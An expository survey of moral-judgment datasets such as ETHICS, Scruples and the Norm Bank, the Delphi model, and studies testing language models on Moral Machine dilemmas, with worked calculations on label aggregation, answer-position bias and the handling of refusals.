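ETHICS has five parts. In the first, annotators judge whether someone has reasonable grounds for treating a person differently or for claiming to deserve something. In the others, they judge whether a character trait fits a person's conduct, whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable, which of two events is more pleasant, and whether a narrator has done something clearly wrong. The last part, on commonsense morality, has about 22,000 scenarios. Roughly half are one or two sentences long, and the other half come from Reddit.

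Hendrycks and colleagues used workers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, who had to pass a test before writing scenarios. For the short commonsense items, each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another, in similar words, in which the narrator doesn't. The researchers steered workers away from divisive topics such as mercy killing.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reproduces a set of four claims from ETHICS in which the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner or otherwise take them out. The claim is reasonable if the reason is an anniversary or the narrator's birthday, but unreasonable if the reason is that his brother has died or that the narrator has cheated on him. Because the claims are worded similarly, a model has to use the stated reason to tell them apart. It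 gets credit only if it classifies all four correctly, so guessing succeeds one time in 16.

For most parts of the dataset, five other workers then relabelled each example, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed. For character traits, they used three workers and required all three to agree. For pleasantness, seven workers ranked the events again, and a majority had to agree with every comparison between adjacent events in the ranking.

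### Making the test harder

A model can do well on such a dataset by relying on incidental wording. If workers often use the word "secretly" when they describe bad conduct, for example, a model can learn to use that word as a cue. Hendrycks and colleagues used adversarial filtering to reduce this problem. They trained two small language models on 80 percent of the examples and tested them on the other 20 percent, then repeated this with different splits until both models had been tested on every example. The examples with the largest average errors became a separate "Hard Test".

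The filter reversed the order of some models on the commonsense items:

| Model | Normal test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, trained on ETHICS | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on ETHICS | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 73.3% | 66.0% |

BERT-base beat the much larger GPT-3 by 13 percentage points on the normal test but lost by 17 on the hard one, where it scored slightly below chance. BERT-base may have relied on cues that GPT-3 could not have learned. But compact versions of BERT and RoBERTa were used to filter the items, so the Hard Test also collects mistakes particular to this family of models. Some items may also be mislabelled, since a wrong label makes an item appear difficult for any good model. A low score on the Hard Test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks moral knowledge than it appears.

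### Rules instead of verdicts

The 104,000 situations in Social Chemistry 101 come from four sources: titles of posts on r/confessions (32,000) and r/AmItheAsshole (30,000), sentences from a corpus of simple stories (30,000), and headlines from the advice column Dear Abby (12,000). Forbes and colleagues used only the titles of the Reddit posts and ignored the verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole.

Annotators read a situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb", as if they were teaching a five-year-old how to behave. Each rule combines a judgment with an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Rules for the same situation can support different conclusions about it. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", example rules include one against injuring people, one against stealing, and one that says it is OK to want revenge.

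An annotator then broke each rule down into 12 attributes, including whether the action is legal and how much social pressure there is for or against it. Two of the attributes are easy to misread:

- **Judgment** runs from "very bad" to "very good" in five steps. Annotators recorded what the rule's author meant, even if they disagreed.
- **Estimated agreement** is the annotator's guess at how many people share the judgment: under 1 percent, about 5 to 25 percent, about 50 percent, about 75 to 90 percent, or over 90 percent.

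An estimate of how many people agree with each rule separates controversial opinions from widely shared ones. For example, the instructions give "It's okay to have an abortion" as a rule that about half of people agree with. But the figure is one person's estimate rather than a count of answers. When 50 annotators assessed each of 400 rules, women and people in cities tended to give higher estimates, though the differences were small.

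The guesses also come from a narrow group. If all 137 workers wrote rules, they averaged more than 2,000 each. Of them, 89 percent identified as white and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America.

Later researchers have treated annotators' estimates of agreement as a measure of real disagreement. Saim and Jiang call a norm "contested" if its estimated agreement is about 50 percent or less, which gives them 4,678 contested situations from r/AmItheAsshole. The forum's readers had voted on these posts, so researchers could compare the estimates with actual verdicts. The comparison would be imperfect because the readers had the whole story and the annotators had only its title.

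A lack of opposing rules also does not show that people agree. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations have only a few rules and that most of these support one side. This is partly because the instructions told annotators not to write a rule and then its opposite. The researchers added rules by reversing judgments, for example from "it is okay" to "it is wrong", until each situation had five. The added rules supply a second side, but nobody had proposed them as rules that people hold.

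### Counting a forum's verdicts

Scruples contains 626,714 verdicts on posts that appeared on r/AmItheAsshole between November 2018 and April 2019. Lourie and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. They removed deleted posts, very short ones and announcements. Posters sometimes edit their stories after reading the replies, so the researchers took the original text from a copy that a bot leaves in the comments.
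2. They collected the comments that reply directly to the post and left out replies to other comments, to make the verdicts more independent.
3. A program searched each comment for one of the forum's five abbreviations and added up the results.

To check the program, the team labelled 625 comments by hand. The program found 94 percent of the verdicts in favour of the poster but only 78 percent of the requests for more information, so its counts slightly understate how often readers felt unable to judge.

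In a sample of 2,500 posts, 54.4 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, 29.8 percent blamed the poster, 8.9 percent blamed nobody, 4.8 percent blamed everybody and 2.1 percent were requests for more information. The first figure depends on counting "NTA" ("not the asshole") as a verdict that the other party is in the wrong, as Scruples does. In one post, the narrator says "Sorry, not interested" to a salesperson and shuts the door. All seven verdicts were NTA, so the dataset records the salesperson as being in the wrong, although the voters may only have meant that the narrator was entitled to close the door.

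Scruples records both the most common verdict (the majority label) and the full spread of verdicts (the label distribution). Researchers can use the distribution to estimate the highest score any model could reach given that people disagree, as others have done for the Moral Machine. Lourie and colleagues put this ceiling at 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the five verdicts equally. Their best model scored 0.31 and human annotators scored 0.49.

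The second part of Scruples reduces the stories to single actions and pairs them at random. Five annotators chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The best model scored 0.78 on these pairs, close to the human score of 0.80. Lourie and colleagues infer that models struggle with the full posts mainly because they have trouble following a complicated story. That is plausible, but random pairs also include many easy comparisons, and choosing between two actions is simpler than choosing among five verdicts.

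### What happens to a post with a 55–45 split

Suppose someone refuses to lend money to a brother and asks a forum for its opinion. Of 100 readers, 55 say the poster was wrong and 45 say the poster was not. What a dataset records depends on its rules:

| Rule | What remains of the post |
|---|---|
| Keep the majority label | "The poster was wrong" |
| Keep the label distribution | 55 percent wrong, 45 percent not wrong |
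| Require 95 percent agreement, as ETHICS does for Reddit posts | Nothing in the main dataset |
| Ask five annotators and require four to agree | A clear-cut label 39 percent of the time, otherwise nothing |

The last row assumes that each annotator has a 55 percent chance of answering "wrong". The chance that at least four of the five do so is

5 × 0.55⁴ × 0.45 + 0.55⁵ = 0.256

and the chance that at least four answer "not wrong" is

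5 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55 + 0.45⁵ = 0.131

The filter therefore keeps 39 percent of such items, and a third of those carry the minority's verdict, so four votes out of five don't prove a consensus. ETHICS isn't necessarily full of controversial items, though, because it asked for clear ones.

Keeping every verdict doesn't remove this uncertainty when a post has few verdicts, and half the posts in Scruples have eight or fewer. If readers in general split 55–45 and eight of them comment, the majority label will match the general view 48 percent of the time and be the opposite 26 percent of the time. The rest will be ties.

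The choice of rule also affects which model looks best. One model might give a 55 percent chance that the poster was wrong, and another 99 percent. Cross-entropy, the measure that Lourie and colleagues prefer, penalises a model for giving a low probability to verdicts that people actually reached:

penalty = −[share saying "wrong" × ln(q) + share saying "not wrong" × ln(1 − q)]

Here q is the model's probability for "wrong", and a lower penalty is better.

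| Model's probability for "wrong" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2.08 |

The second model scores almost perfectly against the majority label but gets a far larger penalty against the label distribution, because it predicts one answer with high confidence on a question that divides people. In the Scruples experiments, models trained on all the verdicts mostly had lower penalties than models trained on majority labels.

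Removing posts on which readers disagree hides that disagreement from the test. If 95 percent of readers agree on each of 600 posts and 55 percent agree on each of another 400, a model that always gives the more popular verdict scores 100 percent on the 600 posts left after filtering. It also scores 100 percent on all 1,000 if the test uses majority labels. But a randomly chosen reader would agree with the model on an average of only 600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.55 = 790 posts. The filtered test measures knowledge of widely shared judgments, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended, and a high score on it is little evidence of how well a model handles the other 400 posts.

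They did put about 1,000 posts with splits between 40–60 and 60–40 in a separate set, and the post about the brother would qualify for it. They then tested whether models were less certain about these posts than about clear ones. Given a pair with one post of each kind, random guessing would identify the divisive post 50 percent of the time. The three models they tested did so between 56 and 69 percent of the time.

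### Who posts, who votes and in what order

People who post on r/AmItheAsshole are unrepresentative of people in conflict, since those who feel no doubt have little reason to ask and those who expect to be condemned may prefer not to. In the Scruples dataset, verdicts favour the poster nearly twice as often as they go against them. This may be because posters generally behave well, choose stories in which they do, or tell those stories favourably, but it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

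Readers see only the poster's side, so a label on such a post reflects their judgment of a written account, not of what happened. The label is still a fair test for a model that reads the same account, but a model trained on thousands of these posts may learn that narrators are usually in the right. ETHICS counters this by including equal numbers of posts with each verdict. This removes an easy cue, but the mix of posts no longer matches the forum's.

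A record in Scruples contains the story and the verdicts but not the voters' age, sex or country. Voters choose which posts to open, so a title about a wedding may attract different people from one about a video game. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

The two datasets that use the forum's verdicts count them differently. Scruples counts comments, while ETHICS adds up the upvotes on each comment and requires at least 100 in total. Suppose 55 comments against the poster have 200 upvotes in total, and 45 in the poster's favour have 3,800. Scruples would record a slim majority against the poster, but ETHICS would record 95 percent agreement in the poster's favour and accept the post as a clear case.

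Upvotes draw on more people, but the order of the comments can influence how they vote. Reddit normally shows highly rated comments near the top, so later readers see the early favourites first. In an extreme case, readers have no opinion of their own and back each side with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. If each side starts with one vote, every final split is equally likely. About 10 percent of posts would then end with at least 95 percent of votes on one side and pass the filter for a strong consensus.

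Real readers have their own views, so the effect must be weaker than that. Counting only direct replies, as Scruples does, may reduce it further but can't eliminate it, since people can read existing comments before they write their own. Neither method distinguishes 100 independent verdicts from a few that many others copied.

### One scale for several datasets

The main part of the Norm Bank combines Social Chemistry 101, the commonsense part of ETHICS, Moral Stories and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Moral Stories contains short stories in which a character can reach a goal by a moral or an immoral action. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains online posts that annotators rated for prejudice and offence. Jiang and colleagues kept the annotators' judgments but converted them to a common format with three classes that roughly mean "good", "okay" and "bad".

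The following examples, all invented except the first, show how answers to four different questions can become the same class:

| Source | What annotators judged | Original answer | Common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Slashing someone's tires | "Very bad", the lowest of five levels | Bad |
| ETHICS | "I told my neighbour I had fed her cat, although I had forgotten" | Clearly wrong | Bad |
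| Moral Stories | Pushing to the front of a queue to catch a train | The immoral action of the two | Bad |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | A joke that women can't drive | Offensive | Bad |

The common scale does not record how good or bad an action is. Social Chemistry 101 gives littering as an example of "bad" and slashing tires as an example of "very bad", but both are simply "bad" on the common scale. Similarly, driving a friend to the airport and buying groceries for a neighbour who is short of money are both "good". The short phrases that accompany the classes, such as "it's rude" or "it's disgusting", preserve some of these distinctions, but an analyst who only counts the classes will miss them.

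Assigning each action a single class can also hide controversy. Social Chemistry 101 gives wearing clothes as an example of something "expected" or "OK". A rule that says abortion is okay belongs at the same level, and only the separate estimate of agreement, which a single class leaves out, shows that people are divided over abortion.

The middle label, between good and bad, is especially hard to apply to ETHICS because its annotators only had to decide whether an act was clearly wrong. "Not clearly wrong" covers both rescuing a drowning child and tying one's shoes. A designer who converts this label to "okay" makes the rescue look morally neutral, while one who converts it to "good" makes tying shoes look like a good deed.

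The total of 1.7 million also overstates the number of separate human judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* reports that the Norm Bank's compilers generated matching pairs of statements for yes-or-no questions. One annotator's judgment that it is rude to quit a job without notice can thus supply both a true statement that it is rude and a false statement that it is polite. The extra examples help a model handle different wordings.

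### Delphi and its critics

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by taking Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained to answer commonsense questions, and training it further on the Norm Bank. Delphi produces a class and a phrase for a short description, and a yes or no for a statement. Small changes in context can alter its output. For example, it labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

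Delphi matched the annotators' judgments on 92.8 percent of Norm Bank examples that were not in its training data, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that such models lack moral sense and need to be taught it explicitly. However, Delphi had been trained on questions from the same sources and in the same format, and GPT-3 had not, which may explain part of the gap. The 92.8 percent also measures agreement with a particular group of paid workers, mostly on situations chosen to be brief and easy to judge.

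The public sent more than four million queries to an online version of Delphi, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers revealed biases and inconsistencies. Some of the examples they present as successes are also doubtful. Delphi called mixing bleach with ammonia "dangerous" but mixing them "for an experiment" okay, although both produce the same poisonous gas. To test for prejudice, the team combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as nationalities and religions, and checked whether Delphi denied any group a right. They added the Social Bias Inference Corpus to the training data to reduce such errors, but some remained.

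Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticized machine learning of ethical judgments in a 2022 paper. Saim and Jiang cite it to warn that a model may absorb its annotators' normative biases, and Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, to support the point that agreement among annotators doesn't make a label morally correct.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's judgments, and that they don't endorse those judgments. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal that a theorist collect many people's judgments and look for shared patterns. Rawls later added that general principles of justice must be able to correct those judgments, and the team agrees that a machine would need such constraints too.

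The reply is a sound defence of research into what people think, but it doesn't fully apply to Delphi. The phrase "it's wrong" reads as a verdict, not as a prediction of what American annotators would say. The training data weren't purely descriptive either, since the researchers admit that they included the corpus on prejudice to make Delphi less racist and sexist. That aim is easy to defend, but the defence has to rest on moral grounds that didn't come from a survey. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States.

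Others who reuse the data also tend to leave out that its judgments are descriptive. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, for example, uses 2,024 items from the Norm Bank as a test of moral reasoning and counts an answer as correct if it matches the stored label.

### Writing the dataset again in Japanese

The simplest way to check an American dataset abroad is to have people elsewhere label it again. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten annotators in India judge each short commonsense scenario, and the majority judgment matched the original label for 93.9 percent of them. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. Relabelling can show whether Indians accept American answers, but it can't reveal norms that the American, Canadian and British writers never thought to ask about.

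For JETHICS, Takeshita and Rzepka instead paid Japanese workers to write new examples. They kept the five parts of ETHICS and most of its question formats, then had three or four other workers check each label. Some of the 77,896 examples describe situations that a translation of ETHICS would be unlikely to contain, such as throwing a stone into a shrine's offering box, singing the theme song of the children's cartoon *Anpanman* at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, or a parent taking a child to a public bath to practise swimming kicks. Japanese workers labelled all three unacceptable.

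OpenAI's GPT-4o got 94.3 percent of a sample of the commonsense items right, but it classified both the cartoon song and the swimming practice as acceptable. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still miss some of the norms that justified building a separate dataset. GPT-4o also made mistakes that have little to do with culture, such as classifying it as unacceptable to go shopping in midsummer without leaving a child in the car.

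The checkers agreed much more on some parts than on others. Takeshita and Rzepka report this as kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.74 for commonsense morality but only 0.18 for the part on well-being, where workers compare two events. If both answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50 percent, and these values correspond to agreement of 87 and 59 percent. One reason for the low agreement on well-being may be that the question changed, since the ETHICS workers had to answer as a typical American would, while the Japanese workers used their own idea of well-being.

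Takeshita and Rzepka argue that the low figure doesn't compromise the dataset, because they excluded items on which the checkers split. That is too optimistic if "split" means a tie, since three checkers choosing between two answers always produce a majority. If people are divided 55–45, that majority will side with the smaller group 43 percent of the time. The researchers also caution that three or four people can't establish what a whole society regards as right.

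The rebuilt dataset uses different situations and judges but keeps the five parts of ETHICS. Four of those parts are based on theories of justice, duty, virtue and utility. A team that started from Japanese moral thought might have divided the subject differently.

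## What do language models appear to prefer when they answer the Moral Machine?

Language models work with text, so researchers who test one on the Moral Machine first have to turn its drawings into words. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, ran the first large test of this kind, in five steps:

1. A program assembles a dilemma from the Moral Machine's characters.
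2. It describes the two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2". Each description says what the car does, who dies and who survives.
3. The model receives both descriptions and an instruction to choose the case that is better for autonomous driving.
4. Another program looks for "Case 1" or "Case 2" in the reply. A reply with a clear choice is a valid response, and Takemoto leaves out all others.
5. The choices go into a file with the same columns as the human data. The original team's code then estimates the nine AMCEs, the average effects of each attribute on a group's chance of survival.

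The text given to language models is more explicit than the drawings shown to people. It uses the word "doctor" instead of an icon, and it describes pedestrians crossing on a red light as "flouting the law", whereas the drawings showed only the signal.

Takemoto tested four models that were prominent in 2023:

| Model | Scenarios | Valid responses | Three strongest preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
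| GPT-3.5 | 50,000 | 95% | More people, humans over pets, women |
| GPT-4 | 10,000 | 95% | Humans over pets, more people, legal crossing |
| PaLM 2 | 50,000 | Almost 100% | Pedestrians, humans over pets, women |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 50,000 | 80% | More people, higher status, passengers |

"7B" means the model has seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Takemoto concluded that most of the models broadly shared people's priorities on species and number, but made more "uncompromising" decisions. Every model except Llama 2 mildly favoured large people over athletes, the reverse of the human preference.

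PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups. When Takemoto asked it to explain why it had spared the smaller group, it often wrote that fewer people would die, although its choice killed more. It gave the same reason for sparing large people instead of athletes when the two groups were equal in number. Either the model miscounted, or its answers depended on something other than the number of victims.

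### A model that always answers "Case 1"

Takemoto released the scripts and answers as *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models*. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment on Llama 2 with the same procedure and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2's valid answers were "(B)", whatever the dilemma.

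A model that always picks the second option should have AMCEs of about zero if each kind of group is equally likely to survive under either option. But the analysis produced strong preferences, most of them the reverse of the earlier ones, so Oh and Demberg checked the program that generated the scenarios. Among the species dilemmas, "Case 1" spared the pets in 6,278 and the humans in 2,039.

Suppose a model answers "Case 1" every time without reading further. It spares the humans in 2,039 of 8,317 dilemmas, or 24.5 percent, and the pets in 75.5 percent. Its AMCE for sparing humans is

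0.245 − 0.755 = −0.51

so it appears to have a strong preference for pets. The same calculation for the other character attributes gives equally strong false preferences. The last column shows the result for the same imaginary model after Oh and Demberg rewrote the generator to balance the options.

| Preference | Times "Case 1" spares the first group | Times it spares the second | AMCE | AMCE with balanced options |
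|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 2,039 | 6,278 | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| More over fewer | 6,256 | 2,086 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Young over old | 2,071 | 6,385 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| Higher over lower status | 6,237 | 2,070 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Fit over large | 6,109 | 2,094 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Women over men | 2,126 | 6,249 | −0.49 | −0.01 |

A model that always answers "Case 2" gets the opposite signs. Its AMCE for age would be 0.51, almost the same as the human figure of 0.49, even though its answers don't depend on age.

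The imbalance was worse for two attributes of the situation. In all 24,831 dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, the generator assigned passengers to one case and pedestrians to the other, without ever switching them. It also never switched the cases for staying on course and swerving. Only legality was balanced between the cases. No analysis of such data can distinguish a preference for pedestrians from a preference for a case label.

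Real models don't give the same answer every time, so the distortion is smaller. If a model chooses by habit in some dilemmas and by content in the rest, the habit raises or lowers the AMCEs by about half the gap between its shares of "Case 1" and "Case 2" answers. Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in 53 percent of its valid answers and "Case 2" in 47 percent, a gap of 6 points, which would create false AMCEs of only 0.03. A habit that was the same in all dilemmas therefore can't explain Llama 2's stronger preferences for character attributes.

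The problem may have been larger for GPT-4. With balanced options, it chose "Case 1" in 33 percent of dilemmas and "Case 2" in 59 percent, and gave no valid answer in the rest. Among valid answers, the gap is 29 points. If GPT-4 favoured "Case 2" as strongly in Takemoto's study, this would have added about 0.14 to its preference for women and subtracted about 0.14 from its preference for fit people. Takemoto did find that GPT-4 favoured women more than people do and slightly favoured large people over fit people.

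### How often the answer changes with the format

A model's choices can also depend on details of the prompt that are irrelevant to the dilemma. Oh and Demberg put the same balanced dilemmas to four openly available models in 16 formats. One format swapped the labels, so that the first outcome became "Case 2", and another swapped the outcomes themselves. Others changed the punctuation, asked which case was "better for you", or told the model never to start its response with "I". The researchers tried each format with both "Case 1"/"Case 2" and "(A)"/"(B)". The middle columns show how often the model chose a different outcome than it did with the original prompt.

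| Model | Labels swapped | Outcomes swapped | "(A)" and "(B)" | Same choice in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 65% | 52% | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 10% | 78% | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 39% | 43% | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 37% | 19% | 20% | 12.6% |

Mistral usually chose the same outcome when only the labels swapped places, but chose the other one when the outcomes swapped places. Oh and Demberg infer that it preferred a particular label. A preference for one position fits these results better, because a model that followed the label would have changed its choice of outcome when the labels swapped.

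The largest model was the most consistent, making the same choice in all 16 formats for 12.6 percent of dilemmas. This result is less bad than it looks, because a single different answer among the 16 is enough to count a dilemma as inconsistent. If the model's changes had been spread evenly and independently over all dilemmas, it would have made the same choice in all 16 formats only about 3 percent of the time. The changes must therefore cluster in some dilemmas, while the model answers others reliably.

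Some of the changes may also have nothing to do with format. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the output, so a model might have answered the same prompt differently a second time. They do not report repeating any prompt unchanged. The largest model changed about 11 percent of its choices when only the punctuation was different, and some of those changes may have been random.

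Survey evidence casts doubt on Oh and Demberg's argument that small changes in wording would not substantially affect people. In the political surveys that Clayton and colleagues repeated, people changed their choice 23 percent of the time when the same two options switched sides. Llama 3.1 did so 19 percent of the time. These figures show that perfect consistency is the wrong standard, but not that the model is more consistent than people, because the subjects were different.

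Llama 3.1's answers on species and number were far more consistent than its answers on gender when the prompt changed. For each character attribute, Oh and Demberg took about 1,000 dilemmas in which the groups differed only in that attribute. They compared the model's answers to three prompts: the original, an altered version, and the altered version with "(A)" and "(B)". The three answers were not all the same in 16 percent of cases for species, 22 percent for number, 45 percent for status, 59 percent for both age and fitness, and 70 percent for gender. Random choices between the two options would differ 75 percent of the time, so the answers on gender were only a little more consistent than chance.

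When Oh and Demberg dismiss Llama 3 (8B), whose averages run from 45 to 67 percent, they take 50 percent as the score expected from guessing. That is correct for two possible answers but too high for three, so the model did somewhat better than they say.

As a check, Oh and Demberg also offered the models a choice between killing a group and sparing it. With the usual labels, Llama 3.1 chose to spare the group 99 percent of the time on average across formats. Llama 2 did so 90 percent of the time, but only 51 percent with "(A)" and "(B)", so it had trouble with the format. Since Llama 3.1, the larger model, could follow the instructions, the researchers attribute its inconsistency in real dilemmas to an inability to reason about competing values.

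A simpler explanation for at least part of Llama 3.1's inconsistency is that a model with no real preference between a man and a woman still has to choose one, so a trivial detail may decide its answer. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore gender, and a machine that did so would look as inconsistent as Llama 3.1 when forced to choose.

### Reading the reply and counting refusals

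However clear a model's preference is, it is recorded only if a program can extract a choice from the reply. Oh and Demberg's code requires each reply to match only one option, which avoids some mistakes but discards answers that a person would understand. For example, "Case 2 would kill more people, so I choose Case 1" mentions both options. A program that takes the first label would record the wrong choice, and one that rejects replies with two labels would record none.

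About 20 percent of Llama 2's answers were invalid, including statements that it could not choose because people would die in both cases. Discarding these answers does not distort the results if the model would have chosen as it did elsewhere, but nobody can check that. For example, if the model answered 800 of 1,000 dilemmas between women and men and spared the women in 440, it would appear to spare women 55 percent of the time. Across all 1,000, the rate could be anywhere from 44 to 64 percent, depending on how it would have chosen in the 200 it refused.

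| How the refusals count | Women spared | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 440 of 800 | 0.10 |
| Split evenly | 540 of 1,000 | 0.08 |
| All for the women | 640 of 1,000 | 0.28 |
| All for the men | 440 of 1,000 | −0.12 |

With 20 percent of the answers missing, even the direction of a weak preference is uncertain. The direction of a strong preference is more certain, because an AMCE of 0.60 among the valid answers would fall only to 0.28 if every missing answer went the other way.

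Refusals are unlikely to be random. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), a study of 19 models, found that models gave definite answers about species and the number of lives but avoided sensitive topics such as gender. The published preference for women may therefore come from an unusual subset of the gender dilemmas.

Discarding refusals can also remove whole models. Takemoto tried the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, got almost no valid responses and omitted it. Oh and Demberg did the same. They think a model that can't resolve such a dilemma should decline and say so, but limiting their comparison to valid responses excluded the one model that behaved this way.

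Excluding refusals keeps the model and human datasets alike, since human respondents could not refuse except by leaving the site. But the AMCEs then describe only what a model does when it chooses, so papers should report the share of refusals alongside them as a separate result.

### Fifty-two models and their updates

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the experiment to 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Most faced 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas, and OpenAI's costly o1 faced 5,000. To compare a model with people, the researchers measured the straight-line distance between its nine AMCEs and the human ones:

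distance = √[sum of (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²]

The GPT-4 family came closest to people's preferences, at a distance of 0.6 to 0.8, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models were at 0.7 to 0.8. Smaller models were typically at 1.2 to 1.5. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer.

Many models showed the same preferences as people, but more strongly. GPT-4's AMCEs for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, so it spared the humans or the larger group in over 95 percent of those dilemmas.

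Newer versions of a model were not reliably closer to human preferences. GPT-3.5's AMCE for legal crossing was 0.7 in its March 2023 version and about zero in later ones. The update from Claude 3 to 3.5 moved Sonnet closer to human preferences and Haiku further away. The largest change was in Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose AMCE for sparing pedestrians went from −0.7 to 0.7 between two versions.

That last result is hard to interpret. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto generated their scenarios by the earlier method, reused the earlier results for four models and do not mention balancing the options. If the generator was unchanged, passengers and pedestrians were still tied to fixed case numbers, so Gemini's swing could reflect a change in how it responds to case labels, to swerving or to pedestrians.

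The fitness results are also doubtful. The study found that GPT-4, Gemini and some Claude models favoured large people, and suggested that models may protect groups they treat as vulnerable. But the original generator put the survival of large people under "Case 2" about three times as often as under "Case 1", so a slight tendency to answer "Case 2" would give the same result. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, they found it hard to conclude that the models preferred either group.

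### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin and colleagues wrote 460 short English dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each one in both orders, giving a dataset of 98,440 entries (460 × 107 × 2). Because both orders are included, a model that always picks the first group spares each group half the time and shows no preference.

Their format differs from Takemoto's in two other ways. It lists the two groups, such as a boy and an elderly man, without saying which one the car will hit if it stays on course. The researchers left this out because they had noticed that models were biased towards the word "swerving" as opposed to "keeping going". The format also gives the model the start of a sentence saying whom the car should save, and asking the model only to complete it reduces refusals but doesn't eliminate them. In a further experiment, the researchers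 altered four open models to suppress refusals, and these models came closer to human answers. How researchers handle refusals can therefore affect the measured preferences as well as the number of answers.

For each of six attributes, Jin and colleagues measured the share of decisions that favoured one side, rather than the AMCE. Their "misalignment" score is the straight-line distance between a model's six shares and the human ones, and can range from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, all from the Llama 3 and 3.1 series. GPT-4o mini was furthest from people because it nearly always favoured the same side on each attribute. For example, it spared humans over pets every time.

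Models' answers varied with the language of the question. Llama 3.1 (70B), the model that best matched human preferences, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, where a lower score means a closer match. It gave more weight to animals' lives in one group of languages, including Georgian and Filipino, than in others. The match was not generally closer in widely spoken languages, and Luxembourgish scored 0.37.

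Clumsy translation could also produce these differences, so they need not come from anything a model has learned about Georgian or Spanish morality. The researchers checked some translations themselves and paid online workers to assess 44 languages, fewer than half of the total. Rewording a dilemma within a language also changed some answers. When two Llama models answered five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages, at least four of the five answers agreed 76 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent expected from coin tosses.

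The studies thus made different choices at five points where the processing can change the result:

| Choice | Takemoto; bin Ahmad and Takemoto | Oh and Demberg's rerun | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of options | Unbalanced in the first study; no balancing described in the second | Each group equally likely in either case | Every dilemma in both orders |
| Reading the answer | "Case 1" or "Case 2" | One clear label, in two label sets | The group named at the end of a supplied sentence |
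| Refusals | Left out of the AMCEs | Left out | Reduced by starting the answer for the model |
| Distance from people | Nine AMCEs | None; share of changed answers instead | Six shares of decisions |
| Human reference | Worldwide averages | Worldwide averages | 130 countries, matched to languages |

The distances in this table use different units. A gap of 0.1 between shares of decisions becomes a gap of 0.2 between AMCEs. A misalignment of 0.6 on Jin and colleagues' scale would be 1.2 on bin Ahmad and Takemoto's, even before adding the three missing attributes. The best models in the two studies both score near 0.6, but this doesn't show that they are equally close to people.

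### Is a coin toss more human than a chatbot?

A model with no preferences provides a baseline for judging these distances. Its nine AMCEs are all zero, so its distance from people is the square root of the sum of the squared human AMCEs, which is about 1.1 using the worldwide averages. The smaller models, at 1.2 to 1.5, were therefore no closer to people than a model that chose at random.

On Jin and colleagues' scale, a coin toss would score about 0.5. At least 16 of their 19 models did worse. Now imagine a model that always follows the human majority, so that it always spares humans, larger groups, the young, people of higher status, the fit and women. It would score about 0.8:

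| Imaginary model | Misalignment | Human decisions it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 50% |
| Always follows the majority | 0.8 | 69% |

A model that always spares the women gives the more popular human answer every time, while one that flips a coin gives it about half the time. The coin flip is still closer to people when closeness is measured as distance from the human figures, which average over millions of respondents. Only about 56 percent of human decisions spare the women, partly because people disagree with each other, so always sparing them is a large error by this measure.

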